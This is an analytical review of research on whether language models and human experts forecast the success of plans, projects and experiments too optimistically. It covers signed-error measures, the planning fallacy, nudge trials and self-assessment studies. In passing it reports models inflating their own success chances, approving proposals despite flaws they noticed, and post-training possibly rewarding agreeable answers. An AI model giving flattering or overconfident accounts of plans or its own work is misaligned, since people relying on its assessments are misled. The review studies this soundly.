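Crowdfunding projects raise their money from the public within weeks, so researchers can collect forecasts before the results exist. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) did this with 30 Kickstarter technology projects in a draft paper, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*. Models predicted which project in each pair would raise more, and saw every pair in both orders, which made 870 comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro ordered about 79% of the pairs correctly, and its full ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the amounts raised.

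This is good evidence that the models can tell more successful projects from less successful ones, because no model could have remembered the results. However, a ranking cannot show whether the models were optimistic. Asking them to forecast the amounts as well would have given a signed error for each project, showing whether the forecast was too high or too low.

*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) argues that scientific journals publish too few failures and that language models inherit this bias. As a test, it proposes giving models the information available at the start of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials, asking for each trial's probability of success, and comparing the answers with the results.

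The proposed measures include the AUROC and the range of forecasts for failed trials, but neither can establish optimism. Any forecast above 0% is too high for a trial that failed, even if the evaluator is perfectly calibrated. A test for optimism needs the signed error over all trials, including successes.

Using only completed trials also raises the success rate, since sponsors sometimes stop a trial early because the treatment isn't working. Leaving those trials out would make an optimistic evaluator look more accurate. The model's training data may also include the results of old trials.

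### Forecasting the effects of policies

Policy forecasts are often estimates of the size of an effect. Vivalt's study of economics experiments, discussed earlier, covers interventions such as school phone bans, help for job seekers and savings programmes. Almost all the experiments were randomised trials, which compare people who received an intervention with similar people who did not. The models forecast each effect from the researchers' plan, which was written before the results existed.

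Vivalt expresses the effects in standard deviations to put different outcomes on one scale. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, an effect of 0.2 means the intervention raised the average score by 2 points. On 862 questions from the 21 most recent papers, GPT-6 Astra's median absolute error was 0.053 standard deviations. Using the average effect from the other papers as the forecast gave a median error of 0.082.

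Always predicting zero had a mean squared error of 0.040, worse than 0.021 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.035 for the average of the other papers. It would also be pessimistic if most of the interventions helped, so a sceptical evaluator is not necessarily accurate.

The study also reports lines fitted to the forecasts and results, with slopes of 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-6 Astra and 0.90 for Claude Fable 5. If these are calibration slopes, the forecasts are slightly too extreme. But the 862 questions come from only 21 papers, so the true slopes may not differ much from 1.

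A slope below 1 does not settle whether the forecasts are too favourable. If the fitted line is

result = a + b × forecast,

then the average signed error is

(1 − b) × mean forecast − a.

Suppose the slope b is 0.86 and the mean forecast is 0.10 standard deviations. The forecasts are then too high by 0.014 on average if the intercept a is zero, but too low by 0.016 if a is 0.03, so the intercept matters more here than the slope.

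The average signed error shows optimism only if outcomes are coded so that a positive effect is always good. Vivalt codes them this way for a chart of forecasts and results, in which few of either are negative and some results are very large and beneficial. She does not report the average signed error for these outcomes, so the study shows that the forecasts were informative but not whether they were optimistic.

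The slope matters to a government that chooses the policy with the best forecast. If the intercept a is zero and the slope b is 0.86, a policy with a forecast effect of 0.30 should produce an effect of about 0.26 on average. This is a mild form of the optimizer's curse, and multiplying every forecast by 0.86 would correct it.

Vivalt also asked each model for a range that should contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained between 75% and 83% of the results. For GPT-5.1, the oldest, they contained only 65%. Its ranges were too narrow, which is a sign of overconfidence, but the percentage does not show whether the results outside them were better or worse than predicted.

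Selection could bias the signed error in either direction. Models drafted 14,103 questions from the study plans, but Vivalt could match only 5,307 of them to a reported result, and further checks reduced that number to 1,459. If researchers are more likely to report outcomes that improved, even an unbiased evaluator would look pessimistic on the remaining results. The focus on randomised trials with registered plans probably reduces this problem, but papers may still omit planned outcomes.

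### Simulating the participants

A language model can also predict an experiment's result by playing the participants. It answers survey questions as many different people, some of whom have received the intervention. The predicted effect is the difference between the average answers of people who received it and those who did not.

As Vivalt describes, Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to predict the results of experiments, mainly survey experiments in psychology and political science. Across 70 such experiments in the United States, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants, the predictions correlated strongly with the real effects, even for studies still unpublished at the model's training cut-off. But they systematically overstated the size of the effects.

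Overstating an effect is optimistic only when the effect is beneficial. If one message raises support for vaccination by 5 points and another lowers it by 5, a model that predicts a rise of 8 and a fall of 8 has errors of +3 and −3. A model could therefore exaggerate every effect and still have an average signed error of zero on a mix of helpful and harmful messages. If a government tested mostly helpful messages, the same exaggeration would look like optimism.

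According to *The AI interviewer*, Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 and recovered 76% of the main effects, but only 47% of the interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. The replications also distorted the effect sizes. A separate team, also led by a Chen, reported about 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments in economics, which does not show the direction of the mistakes.

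Realistic answers from simulated people are not evidence that a predicted effect is right. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) tested this with an experiment on 11 climate messages and exercises, with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. Three small models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, simulated each participant's belief in climate change, support for climate policies and willingness to do a task that would get trees planted. All answers were on a scale from 0 to 100.

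The simulated answers differed from the real ones by 24 to 26 points on average, similar to the 23 to 24 points for predictions from two standard statistical methods. But the models' estimates of the interventions' effects were off by about 9 points on average, twice the error of the statistical methods.

The two kinds of error can differ because an effect is a difference between groups:

error in effect = error in treated average − error in untreated average.

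If a model's answers are 20 points too high in both the treated and untreated groups, the predicted effect is still correct. Answers that are 3 points too high in the treated group and 3 points too low in the untreated group are much closer to the true values, but they make the predicted effect 6 points too high. Across countries, the correlation between error in the answers and error in the predicted effect was only 0.10.

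In Li and Ji's tests, choosing the prompt that gave the most realistic simulations usually made predictions of an experiment's effects less accurate. They compared prompts using only untreated participants, as a researcher would have to do before running an experiment. Adding answers from six similar real people gave the most realistic simulations for all three models, but increased the error in the predicted effect in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku's predictions about the tree-planting task, the error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. A prompt that made the models reason through a person's values and beliefs first had mixed results for realism, but reduced the error in eight of the nine combinations.

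The models erred partly because they linked attitudes too closely to behaviour. Among real participants, the correlation between belief in climate change and effort on the tree-planting task was 0.11. In GPT-4o-mini's simulations it was 0.39 with the basic prompt and 0.75 with the reasoning prompt. An evaluator with this fault may predict that a campaign will change behaviour because it predicts a change in attitudes.

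That does not always produce optimism. Li and Ji's main error measure does not show whether predictions were too high or too low, but they also examined three interventions more closely. They describe the predicted effects on attitudes as too high, but the predicted effect on behaviour as too low for an exercise in which people wrote a letter as their future selves. The direction of the error can therefore differ between two outcomes of the same experiment. The models were small and already dated in 2026, and newer ones may do better, particularly if asked to forecast the effect directly, as in Vivalt's study.

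### Leaning towards "yes"

On general forecasting questions, such as those on prediction markets, a model might show a related bias, acquiescence, by giving too high a probability to whatever event the question names.

Known outcomes can separate acquiescence from optimism if "yes" is good on some questions ("Will the company reach profitability this year?") and bad on others ("Will the company close this year?"). Suppose a model adds y points to the chance of any event a question names and o points to the chance of any good result. Its average signed errors, measured as the forecast of "yes" minus the share of questions that resolved "yes", are

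y + o when "yes" is good, and y − o when "yes" is bad.

If the errors are +10 points on the first kind of question and +4 on the second, the lean towards "yes" is 7 points and the optimism is 3. The two kinds of question can be about different events, unlike the paired questions in OptimismBench. A dataset with only one kind gives either the sum of the two biases or their difference, so it cannot show how much of the error is optimism.

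A lean towards "yes" might also reflect ignorance. If 35% of questions resolve "yes" and a model with no useful knowledge answers 50% every time, its forecasts are 15 percentage points too high on average. The same model would seem to lean towards "no" if most questions resolved "yes".

Brier scores can easily hide a model's lean towards "yes". *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) tested six models, without search access, on prediction-market questions that resolved after the models' training cut-offs. The strongest models barely beat a forecaster that always gives the base rate, and a question's subject affected scores more than model size did. If 35% of the questions resolve "yes", always answering 35% gives a Brier score of 0.2275. A uniform lean of 10 points adds only 0.01 to a model's score, so two models with nearly equal scores could differ substantially in how much they favour "yes".

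## How human evaluators compare

People are often too optimistic about their own plans, while outsiders judging the same plans can be too pessimistic. A language model that reviews somebody else's proposal should therefore be compared with human outsiders. An agent that forecasts its own success is closer to the planner's position, so it should be compared with people judging their own plans.

### The planning fallacy

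In 1979, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky coined the term "planning fallacy" for people's confidence that their own project will go as planned, even though they know that most similar projects have run late. In 2003, Lovallo and Kahneman widened the definition to include underestimates of cost and risk and overestimates of benefits.

Kahneman and Tversky traced the error to people taking the inside view, which means predicting from the steps of the project at hand. Someone can instead take the outside view and look at how similar projects turned out. For example, a student taking the inside view estimates when she will finish an essay by counting her free evenings this week. If she took the outside view, she would notice that she handed in her last five essays on the day of the deadline.

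Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would submit their final-year theses. The 33 who eventually submitted had predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. The other four had still not finished two semesters later, so the true error was larger. Only 30% of the students met their best estimate, and only 49% met the date they gave when told to assume everything would go as badly as possible.

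The students were badly optimistic, but those who expected to take longer usually did, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. Similarly, an evaluator that adds the same amount to every plan's chances can be too optimistic and still distinguish stronger plans from weaker ones.

In two later studies, students also stated how certain they were of finishing by the time they had predicted. These ratings are probability forecasts, so subtracting the share of students who finished by their predicted time from the average rating gives a signed error.

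| Task | Average stated chance | Finished in time | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| School projects | 74% | 37% | +37 points |
| Tasks outside school | 70% | 43% | +27 points |
| School projects, thinking aloud | 84% | 44% | +40 points |

These errors are similar in size to those of GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5, which overestimated their chances of success on coding tasks by 35 and 37 percentage points. The comparison is loose because the students chose their own dates and could have improved their odds by naming later ones, whereas an agent cannot change the tests it has to pass.

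The size of the error also depends on what counts as success. Among students whose school projects had an outside deadline, 81% met the deadline but only 39% finished by the date they had predicted. A forecast of a 74% chance of finishing would be far too high for the predicted date but slightly too low for the deadline.

Telling some of the students that researchers would check their predictions made no difference to the error, so they do not seem to have been trying to impress anyone. When Buehler and colleagues asked students to think aloud while predicting, 71% of their thoughts were about how they would do the work, 3% about what might go wrong, and 7% about earlier projects. Students could remember missing earlier predictions, but they blamed temporary and unusual causes more for their own failures than for a friend's. *Backward planning*, a later paper, notes that researchers have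 since found the same underestimation in many kinds of personal, academic and work tasks.

### What outsiders predict

Buehler and colleagues tested outsiders' predictions using a computer exercise that took students about an hour. Students had one or two weeks to do it, and the computer recorded when they finished. The researchers then matched three observers with each of 41 students who had predicted their finish time without special instructions. All three observers knew the student's deadline and prediction. One also read the thoughts the student had written while predicting, another saw how close to the deadline the student usually finished, and the third saw both.

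| Forecaster | Average forecast | Average actual time | Average miss in either direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student doing the exercise | 5.5 days | 6.8 days | 1.8 days |
| Observer with the student's thoughts | 8.0 days | 6.8 days | 2.8 days |
| Observer with the student's past record | 8.8 days | 6.8 days | 2.7 days |
| Observer with both | 8.7 days | 6.8 days | 2.6 days |

On average, the students were 1.3 days too optimistic and the observers were 1.7 days too pessimistic. Neither group was clearly more accurate, since the difference in their average errors could be due to chance.

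The students were optimistic and the observers pessimistic partly because the observers were more likely to take the outside view. Nearly half of the observers mentioned the student's past record, compared with 2% of the students. But observers who saw only the student's thoughts were also pessimistic, so the record can't be the whole explanation. Among those observers, 59% mentioned possible problems, compared with 10% of the students.

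Observers were too pessimistic about these students, who finished earlier than their past habits suggested, but Buehler and colleagues expect observers to be too optimistic about people who finish later than usual. Still, the results suggest that the planning fallacy is the wrong baseline for a model that judges other people's proposals. If such a model were optimistic, it would differ from the human observers in this study.

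The coding agents that overestimated how long their own tasks would take erred in the same direction as the observers. But the agents were estimating time spent working, while the students and observers were estimating the day on which someone would get round to an hour's work.

### Large projects and deliberate misstatement

The most famous overruns are in public projects. Buehler and colleagues cite the Sydney Opera House, which planners in 1957 expected to open in early 1963 and cost $7 million. A smaller version opened in 1973 and cost $102 million, almost 15 times the estimate. The builders of the Channel Tunnel expected to spend £4.9 billion, but by 1994 the likely cost was at least £10 billion.

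These projects are famous because they went wrong, so they cannot show how optimistic planners are on average. Buehler and colleagues describe less selective evidence from an older study, in which professional engineers consistently underestimated how long equipment overhauls at power stations would take.

People who want a government to approve a project may deliberately understate its cost and duration, so an overrun doesn't prove that the forecasters made an honest mistake. Competition could also cause overruns, even if everyone is honest. If a government picks the cheapest of several noisy estimates, the optimizer's curse implies that the project will probably cost more than that estimate.

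Forecasts and results alone cannot separate these explanations, because all of them produce a positive signed error. One test would be to compare the estimate in a funding application with one the same planners give in confidence, when they have nothing to gain. If only the public estimate is too low, the planners are misstating the cost. If both are too low, at least part of the error is sincere. Buehler's students were too optimistic even though they had no funding to win, so people can be too optimistic without intending to deceive, but promoters of public works may still be understating costs deliberately.

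If a proposal's promoter has understated the budget, an evaluator that accepts that figure will be too optimistic even if its own reasoning is sound.

### Reference class forecasting

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large infrastructure projects, turned the outside view into a procedure called reference class forecasting. The forecaster collects similar finished projects, calculates how far each one missed its original estimate, and uses those errors to adjust the new estimate.

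Suppose a city expects a tram line to cost £100 million and finds records of 20 earlier lines. Ten of them cost at most 30% more than estimated, and 16 cost at most 60% more. If the new line is typical of the group, a budget of £130 million has about a 50% chance of being enough, and £160 million has about an 80% chance.

The method corrects sincere optimism and habitual misstatement equally well, because it uses the size of past errors, not their cause. It works less well if planners react to it. A promoter who knows that officials will add 30% could submit a lower estimate.

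Choosing the reference class is also difficult. A narrow class may contain too few projects, and a broad one may include projects too different to compare. *Planning Fallacy*, a forum post that recommends the outside view, advises asking how long similar projects took while ignoring anything special about the new one, and asserts that the answer is true.

Buehler and colleagues' experiments support a weaker claim. They divided the students doing the computer exercise into three groups. The control group only predicted when they would finish. Before predicting, the second group recalled when they usually finished such work, and the third group did the same and also described how they might finish the current exercise at their usual time.

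| Group | Predicted | Actual | Finished in predicted time | Average miss in either direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 5.5 days | 6.8 days | 29% | 1.8 days |
| Recalled the past | 5.3 days | 6.3 days | 38% | 2.0 days |
| Connected the past to this task | 7.0 days | 7.0 days | 60% | 1.9 days |

Remembering the past did not help students much on its own. Connecting it to the task removed the optimism on average, but individual predictions were no more accurate. Some students had become too pessimistic, and their errors cancelled those of students who were still too optimistic.

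Following the post's advice literally would have made the students' forecasts too pessimistic instead of too optimistic. The students said they usually finished 1.3 days before a deadline. The average deadline was about 10.5 days away, so a forecast based only on their habits would have been about 9.2 days. They actually took about 6.7 days.

This experiment tests the outside view in individuals, using their own recollections. Reference class forecasting for tram lines would use recorded costs from many projects. Those records should be more reliable than memory, but the forecast can still be poor if the new project differs from the old ones.

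### Experts rating research ideas

Si and colleagues asked people to rate research ideas written by others, then compared those ratings with results. Ratings of expected effectiveness fell by 1.88 points out of 10 for machine-written ideas after researchers carried them out, but by only 0.05 for human-written ideas. All the raters were people, so the result is evidence of human optimism about machine-written proposals. It doesn't show how a model would have rated them.

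Si and colleagues collected three other scores both before and after the work.

| Score | Machine-written ideas, before and after | Human-written ideas, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 → 4.73 | 4.91 → 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 → 3.90 | 4.40 → 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 → 4.13 | 4.83 → 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 → 3.41 | 4.60 → 3.97 |

The overall score of the human-written ideas fell by 0.63 points, either because the first raters were somewhat too generous to those ideas as well or because the later raters applied a stricter standard. The overall score of the machine-written ideas fell by 1.35 points more than that, so a general change in strictness cannot account for their whole drop.

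The study used 79 reviewers before the work was done and 58 afterwards, and its acknowledgements list more than a dozen people in both groups. The change in reviewers could still matter if the new ones were stricter specifically about the kinds of ideas the model wrote.

The two panels also judged different things. Some of the first reviewers wrote that an idea would be exciting if the experiments succeeded, which is not a forecast that they would. Reviewers who judged the finished work could see whether the method had worked, and they noticed missing comparisons, unsuitable measurements and high computing costs that the first panel had mostly overlooked.

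Changes to the experiments explain little of the drop. The researchers made about three changes per idea, and in six of the machine-written ideas they replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one. One of these ideas had earned high marks for excitement partly because it promised ratings from native speakers of several languages. Excluding these six ideas did not change the conclusions. Researchers also spent less time on the machine-written ideas, an average of 94 hours compared with 113 for the human-written ones, although reviewers rated the code equally well.

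The study shows that experts overrated the machine-written ideas relative to the human-written ones, but its sample of 24 machine-written and 19 human-written ideas is too small to show that the machine-written ideas were worse. Effectiveness scores dropped more for the machine-written ideas, and the difference between the drops is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.003). The difference between the final scores, 4.13 for machine-written ideas and 4.78 for human-written ones, could easily be chance (p = 0.27).

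The ideas also covered only new ways of prompting language models, and the machine-written ones all came from one agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Experts may rate differently when the ideas are in biology or come from a newer model.

The experts were also not very good at picking out the best ideas. Their scores before the work mostly had only a weak correlation with the scores afterwards, and for excitement about machine-written ideas the correlation was moderately negative. Subtracting the average error from each score would therefore not have made the ratings a reliable guide.

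The experts who judged the SoundnessBench proposals were much stricter than the models, but we cannot tell from this whether the experts were less optimistic, because there are no results to compare with their judgments.

### Experts forecasting the effects of nudges

Government trials of "nudges" provide larger samples and measured results. A nudge is a small change in how officials present a choice, such as a reminder letter or a simpler form. DellaVigna and Linos (2020), in *RCTs to Scale*, obtained the results of every trial that two American nudge units ran from 2015 to mid-2019, and analysed 126 randomised trials with more than 23 million participants. On average, a nudge raised the share of people who did what officials wanted by 1.4 percentage points, from 17.2%.

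DellaVigna and Linos also asked researchers and practitioners to forecast the average effect, which turned out to be 1.4 points. The median forecast was 4 points and the mean was 5.8. The median forecaster was therefore 2.6 points too optimistic, and would have been closer by forecasting zero. People who ran nudges professionally did much better, with a median forecast of 1.95 points.

The same forecasters were not too optimistic about published trials. In 26 trials from academic journals, the average effect was 8.7 points, compared with a median forecast of 6 and a mean of 8. One explanation is that the forecasters knew the published results and expected similar effects in government trials.

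Published effects can be misleading because a small trial must find a large effect to reach statistical significance. The typical group in the academic trials had 484 people, and the smallest effect the trial had an 80% chance of detecting was 6.3 points. This figure is 2.8 times the standard error, so the standard error was about 2.25 points. A result becomes significant at 1.96 standard errors, which gives

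smallest significant effect = 1.96 × 2.25 ≈ 4.4 points.

A trial of this size could therefore show a significant benefit only if its estimate was at least three times the average effect in the government trials. For the typical government group of about 10,000 people, the same calculation gives a minimum significant estimate of about 0.6 points.

If researchers mostly publish significant results, the small trials that are published will overstate the usual effect of nudges. DellaVigna and Linos estimated that trials with no significant result had only about a 10% chance of publication. In the 2022 journal version of their paper, they attributed about 70% of the difference between the academic and government results to this selection, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges.

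This is strong evidence of optimism because the units kept records of every trial, including the 87% that never appeared in an academic paper or working paper. But forecasts of the average effect do not show whether the forecasters could tell which trials would work best.

### People and models answering the same questions

Few studies give people and models the same test. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) compared them on five tasks. In three of these, participants tried a few examples, predicted how many of the remaining questions they would get right, answered them without feedback, and then estimated their score. The three tasks were identifying rough sketches, answering difficult trivia, and guessing facts about an unnamed university.

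The table shows the average error in these estimates, as a percentage of the questions. A positive figure means that participants overestimated their score.

| Participants | Sketches, before and after | Trivia, before and after | University, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | +4 → +2 | −2 → −8 | +8 → +4 |
| ChatGPT | +4 → +18 | +15 → +15 | +21 → +22 |
| Gemini | +46 → +67 | +22 → +30 | +4 → +12 |
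| Claude Sonnet | – | −9 → −5 | −1 → +3 |
| Claude Haiku | – | +7 → +2 | +13 → +11 |

Gemini's result on the sketches is the most extreme. It predicted that it would identify 10 of the 20 sketches, identified about 1, and then estimated that it had identified 14.

In the study covered by Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, a Carnegie Mellon University news story, both people and Claude Haiku lowered their estimates of their own performance after the tasks. People did so on all three tasks, but on the trivia questions this increased their average error. They ended up estimating that they had answered fewer than half of the questions correctly, which is worse than guessing. Claude Haiku did so on both of its tasks, and its estimates became more accurate each time. These results are more mixed than the news story's summary, which says that only people could adjust their expectations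 afterwards.

Predictions made before the tasks were not always too optimistic. People's trivia predictions were close to their actual scores, and Claude Sonnet's predictions were too low on both of its tasks. The safest conclusion is that ChatGPT and Gemini usually did not become more realistic after doing the work, whereas people and Haiku often did.

Cash and colleagues suggest that people can use their experience of finding a question hard, an experience a language model may lack. This would explain why people lowered their estimates without seeing any answers. But the study measured only the estimates, so it cannot establish how people or models produced them.

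The other two tasks were predicting American football results and Oscar winners. People got 61% of the football games right and estimated their score at 59%. ChatGPT got 66% and estimated 67%, and Google's Bard got 57% and estimated 66%. Such estimates measure confidence in one's own picks, not optimism about plans.

These models are now old. Cash and colleagues collected their data between November 2023 and March 2025, using the best free versions available at the time, the newest of which was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They found no clear improvement across the generations they tested, but this is weak evidence about newer models, especially because the tasks changed along with the models.

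The human and machine samples also differ. The researchers recruited between 106 and 502 people per task, each with their own knowledge and habits. They repeated the trivia and university tests 100 times with each model, which is more like asking one person 100 times than asking 100 people. The small spread in each model's answers therefore makes the results look like stronger evidence about models in general than they are.

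In a Psychonomic Society podcast, *The overconfidence of LLMs*, Oppenheimer gives an example closer to judging plans. He asked GPT which publications had a better than 30% chance of accepting an opinion article he had written. He followed its advice, and about 5% accepted. If the advice was meant as a forecast, it was at least 25 points too optimistic for those publications. But this is one person's recollection, and selecting only the publications with high forecasts would exaggerate the error. No colleague or editor forecast the same submissions, so the example cannot show that a person would have done better.

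### Conditions for a fair comparison

People and the model must judge the same plans for their optimism to be comparable. The students' 37-point error on school projects and an agent's 37-point error on software do not show that they are equally optimistic, because the tasks had different success rates. When a task becomes harder, people's confidence often changes less than their performance, so the same group can look optimistic on difficult tasks and pessimistic on easy ones.

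When humans and language models evaluate the same plans, comparing their average forecasts shows which group is more lenient, but determining which is more accurate requires the plans' outcomes.

Human and model evaluators also need the same information. In the computer exercise, observers who saw the students' thoughts predicted an average of 8.0 days, and those who saw past records predicted 8.8. If experts are given a finished paper and a model is given only the proposal, their ratings could differ because of either judgement or information, and the comparison couldn't separate the two. The plans should also be anonymous, unless the aim is to measure how authorship affects the ratings.

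Experts and the model must also use the same success criterion. If experts rate how exciting an idea would be if it worked, while the model estimates how likely it is to work, their answers can't be compared for accuracy. Both should forecast the same measured result by the same date, without assuming success.

Incentives are harder to match between people and models. The people in Cash and colleagues' study earned one or two cents for each correct answer, depending on the task, and up to ten cents for an accurate estimate of their score. Such small payments may encourage some care, but they create far less pressure than an investor or a civil servant faces when their career depends on a project. Describing a reward in a prompt may not affect a model the way a real reward affects a person. At a minimum, neither the people nor the model should gain from a favourable rating, and both should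 answer privately before seeing the other's forecast.

Averaging the probabilities given by five experts does not change their average signed error, because the bias of the average is the average of their biases. It usually improves their Brier score, though, because individual errors partly cancel. A comparison of overall accuracy between a panel of five and a single answer from a model should therefore also report how one expert performs.

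Some studies meet several of these conditions but cannot measure optimism. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), people and models chose between two abstracts. Both were more often right when they were more confident, which the study describes as calibration. Their confidence was therefore informative, but stated probabilities could still be too high or too low. The comparison between experts and a trained model on 45 pairs of AI research ideas also asked only for choices, so it cannot measure optimism either.

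The ideas that Si and colleagues tested would allow a more direct comparison. A researcher could ask a language model to score the original proposals' expected effectiveness on the same scale from 1 to 10, then subtract the scores given after execution, which were 4.13 for machine-written ideas and 4.78 for human-written ones. The resulting errors could be compared with the human raters' errors of 1.88 and 0.05. Because Si and colleagues released their data, the model would need to have finished training before the results became public and to work without a web search.

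## Where the optimism comes from, and which corrections follow

The right correction for optimism depends on what causes it. More examples of failure might help an evaluator that was trained on too little text about failure, but they would not help one that detects weak plans and approves them anyway. Researchers have suggested several causes, and more than one may affect the same model.

### Training text with too few failures

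Language models learn from published text, which contains a much larger share of successes than research produces. In *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, Sungmin Lee argues that models therefore expect too many plans to succeed. Lee cites a comparison of psychology papers in which 96% of 152 ordinary ones reported positive results. Among 71 registered reports, which journals commit to publishing whatever the outcome, only 44% did.

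This is good evidence that the literature is skewed, but a model trained on it won't necessarily be optimistic. The literature also includes overall failure rates, such as Lee's figure that over 90% of drug candidates entering clinical trials fail. A model could learn that rate from one sentence without reading about each failure.

Lee proposed a test on completed clinical trials but reported no results. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *CT Open*. They gave models the plans of drug trials and asked, for example, whether the treatment would do significantly better than the comparison. The two test sets have 605 and 857 questions. To prevent leakage, Wang and colleagues used only trials with no results online before a cut-off date. When they checked 50 of these trials by hand, the only possible leak they found was a blurry photograph of a conference poster on LinkedIn.

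The models chose an answer without giving a probability, and the main results are balanced accuracy (the average of the share of successes and the share of failures predicted correctly) and macro F1. On yes-or-no questions, neither score can show optimism, because both stay the same if successes and failures swap places. For example, if 20 of 100 trials succeed, and a model predicts success for 16 of them and for 24 of the 80 failures, it predicts 40 successes, 20 too many. If 80 trials succeed, and a model predicts failure for 24 of them and for 16 of the 20 failures, it predicts 60 successes, 20 too few. Balanced accuracy is 75% in both cases, and macro F1 is also identical.

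These scores don't settle Lee's hypothesis, but the same predictions could be used to test it by comparing the number of predicted successes with the number of actual ones. Lee also suggests comparing medical fields. If missing failures cause the optimism, models should overestimate success most in the fields that publish the fewest failures.

The correction is to publish more failures and train models on them. Lee cites work by Toniato and colleagues (2025), who improved a language model's predictions of chemical reactions by adding failed reactions to its training data. Lee expects failures to help only if the records separate badly designed tests from sound tests of ideas that didn't work. Lee also predicts that giving a model only successful trials as background would make its forecasts worse.

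### Training that rewards agreeable answers

Developers first train a model to predict text, which produces a base model. They then post-train it on example answers and ratings to turn it into a useful chatbot. If raters prefer encouraging answers, post-training could make the model evaluate plans too favourably.

If this were the main cause, post-training should push most models in the same direction. Cho and Koshiyama compared the Skew (the sum of the two stated chances, minus 100) of 11 base models and their chat versions.

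| Model | Base | Chat | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | −15.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | −14.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | +25.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | +20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 |
| Gemma-2-2b | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 |
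| Mistral-Small-24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 |

Skew fell in all five Qwen models and rose in all four Llama models. Models from the same developer probably share most of their post-training method, so this is closer to evidence from four developers than from 11 models. Skew fell for two of those developers and rose for the other two.

Skew may measure acquiescence rather than optimism. Llama-3.2-1B's two answers added up to 66 on average before post-training and 107 afterwards. The chat version may affirm whatever it is asked about more readily, which would fit the idea that training makes models agreeable, but this doesn't show that it became more favourable to plans. Its answers also became more consistent, since they should add up to 100. Cho and Koshiyama write that post-training compresses the bias in all five Qwen pairs, but Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B both moved further from zero.

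Some base models also often failed to follow the answer format. Mistral's base model gave a usable answer only 11% of the time, and the two larger Llama base models did so about 60% of the time.

Ho and colleagues instead compared approval rates before and after instruction tuning. Qwen3.5-35B approved 81.0% of the low-soundness proposals and 92.5% of the high-soundness ones before tuning, and 80.8% and 92.8% after. By the reviewers' labels, this model was therefore about as lenient before tuning as after. Tuning did make it respond less to the strict prompt. With that prompt, the base version approved 1.3% of the low-soundness proposals and 3.4% of the high-soundness ones, while the tuned version approved 10.7% and 17.2%.

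If post-training makes some models optimistic, their developers could reward accurate forecasts instead of pleasing ones. Cho and Koshiyama hypothesize that Qwen's training put more weight on truthfulness and Llama's on helpfulness. A company that uses other developers' models can't change their training, but it can compare several models on its own plans.

### Flaws that evaluators miss

People usually write plans to persuade, so a plan's strengths are easier to see than its flaws. An evaluator that misses the flaws may rate the plan too highly.

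Ho and colleagues tested whether GPT-5.4 can detect flaws at all. They replaced the datasets and measures in 100 high-soundness proposals with ones from a different field, so that the experiments no longer matched the hypothesis. GPT-5.4 approved 77% of the original proposals and 1% of the altered ones. Its sensitivity (d′) was about 3.1, compared with 1.04 when it had to distinguish sound from unsound proposals that were unaltered.

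Ho and colleagues leave planting milder flaws, such as missing baselines or test data leaking into training, to future versions of the benchmark. Their claim that GPT-5.4 is insensitive to subtler flaws rests on its approval of 35.4% of the low-soundness proposals. Those proposals differ from the sound ones in many ways, and some of the reviewers' labels may be wrong, so the approvals do not show which flaws the model missed. A better test would add one flaw at a time to sound proposals, from a missing comparison to an irrelevant dataset, and record how much the approval rate falls each time.

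Sometimes a model mentions a flaw and approves the proposal anyway. GPT-5.4 raised concerns about unfair comparisons in a weak proposal called FreeLM but still rated it high because of the overall design. Claude Opus 4.6 suggested that the efficiency measurements missing from the audio and video proposal described earlier might be implicitly covered.

Overlooking a flaw and giving it too little weight call for different corrections. A checklist or a prompt that asks for flaws can help an evaluator that overlooks them. An evaluator that finds flaws but gives them too little weight could list them and leave the verdict to a person or to a formula fitted to past results.

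Missed flaws explain weak discrimination better than they explain optimism. Suppose 60% of plans with no visible flaws fail. An evaluator that cannot detect their hidden flaws could still give each plan a 40% chance of success and be right on average. It becomes optimistic if it assumes that plans with no visible flaws have none at all.

### Neglected base rates

An evaluator could avoid that mistake by starting from the base rate, the share of similar plans that succeed. People who take the inside view often fail to do this, and language models may too. If so, giving them the base rate should help.

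The control questions in OptimismBench do not test this, because the model only has to repeat a stated number. A better test would describe a particular plan, state a base rate, and then change only the base rate. Suppose descriptions like this one are twice as common among successes as among failures. Then

odds of success = 2 × base odds,

so the forecast should be 18% if the base rate is 10%, and 57% if it is 40%. An evaluator that answers 55% both times is neglecting the base rate.

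Models may also combine information poorly when they have it. Cho and Koshiyama checked whether estimates rise and fall with the strength of the evidence. For the five models they tested in English, 28–33% of the changes in estimates went the wrong way.

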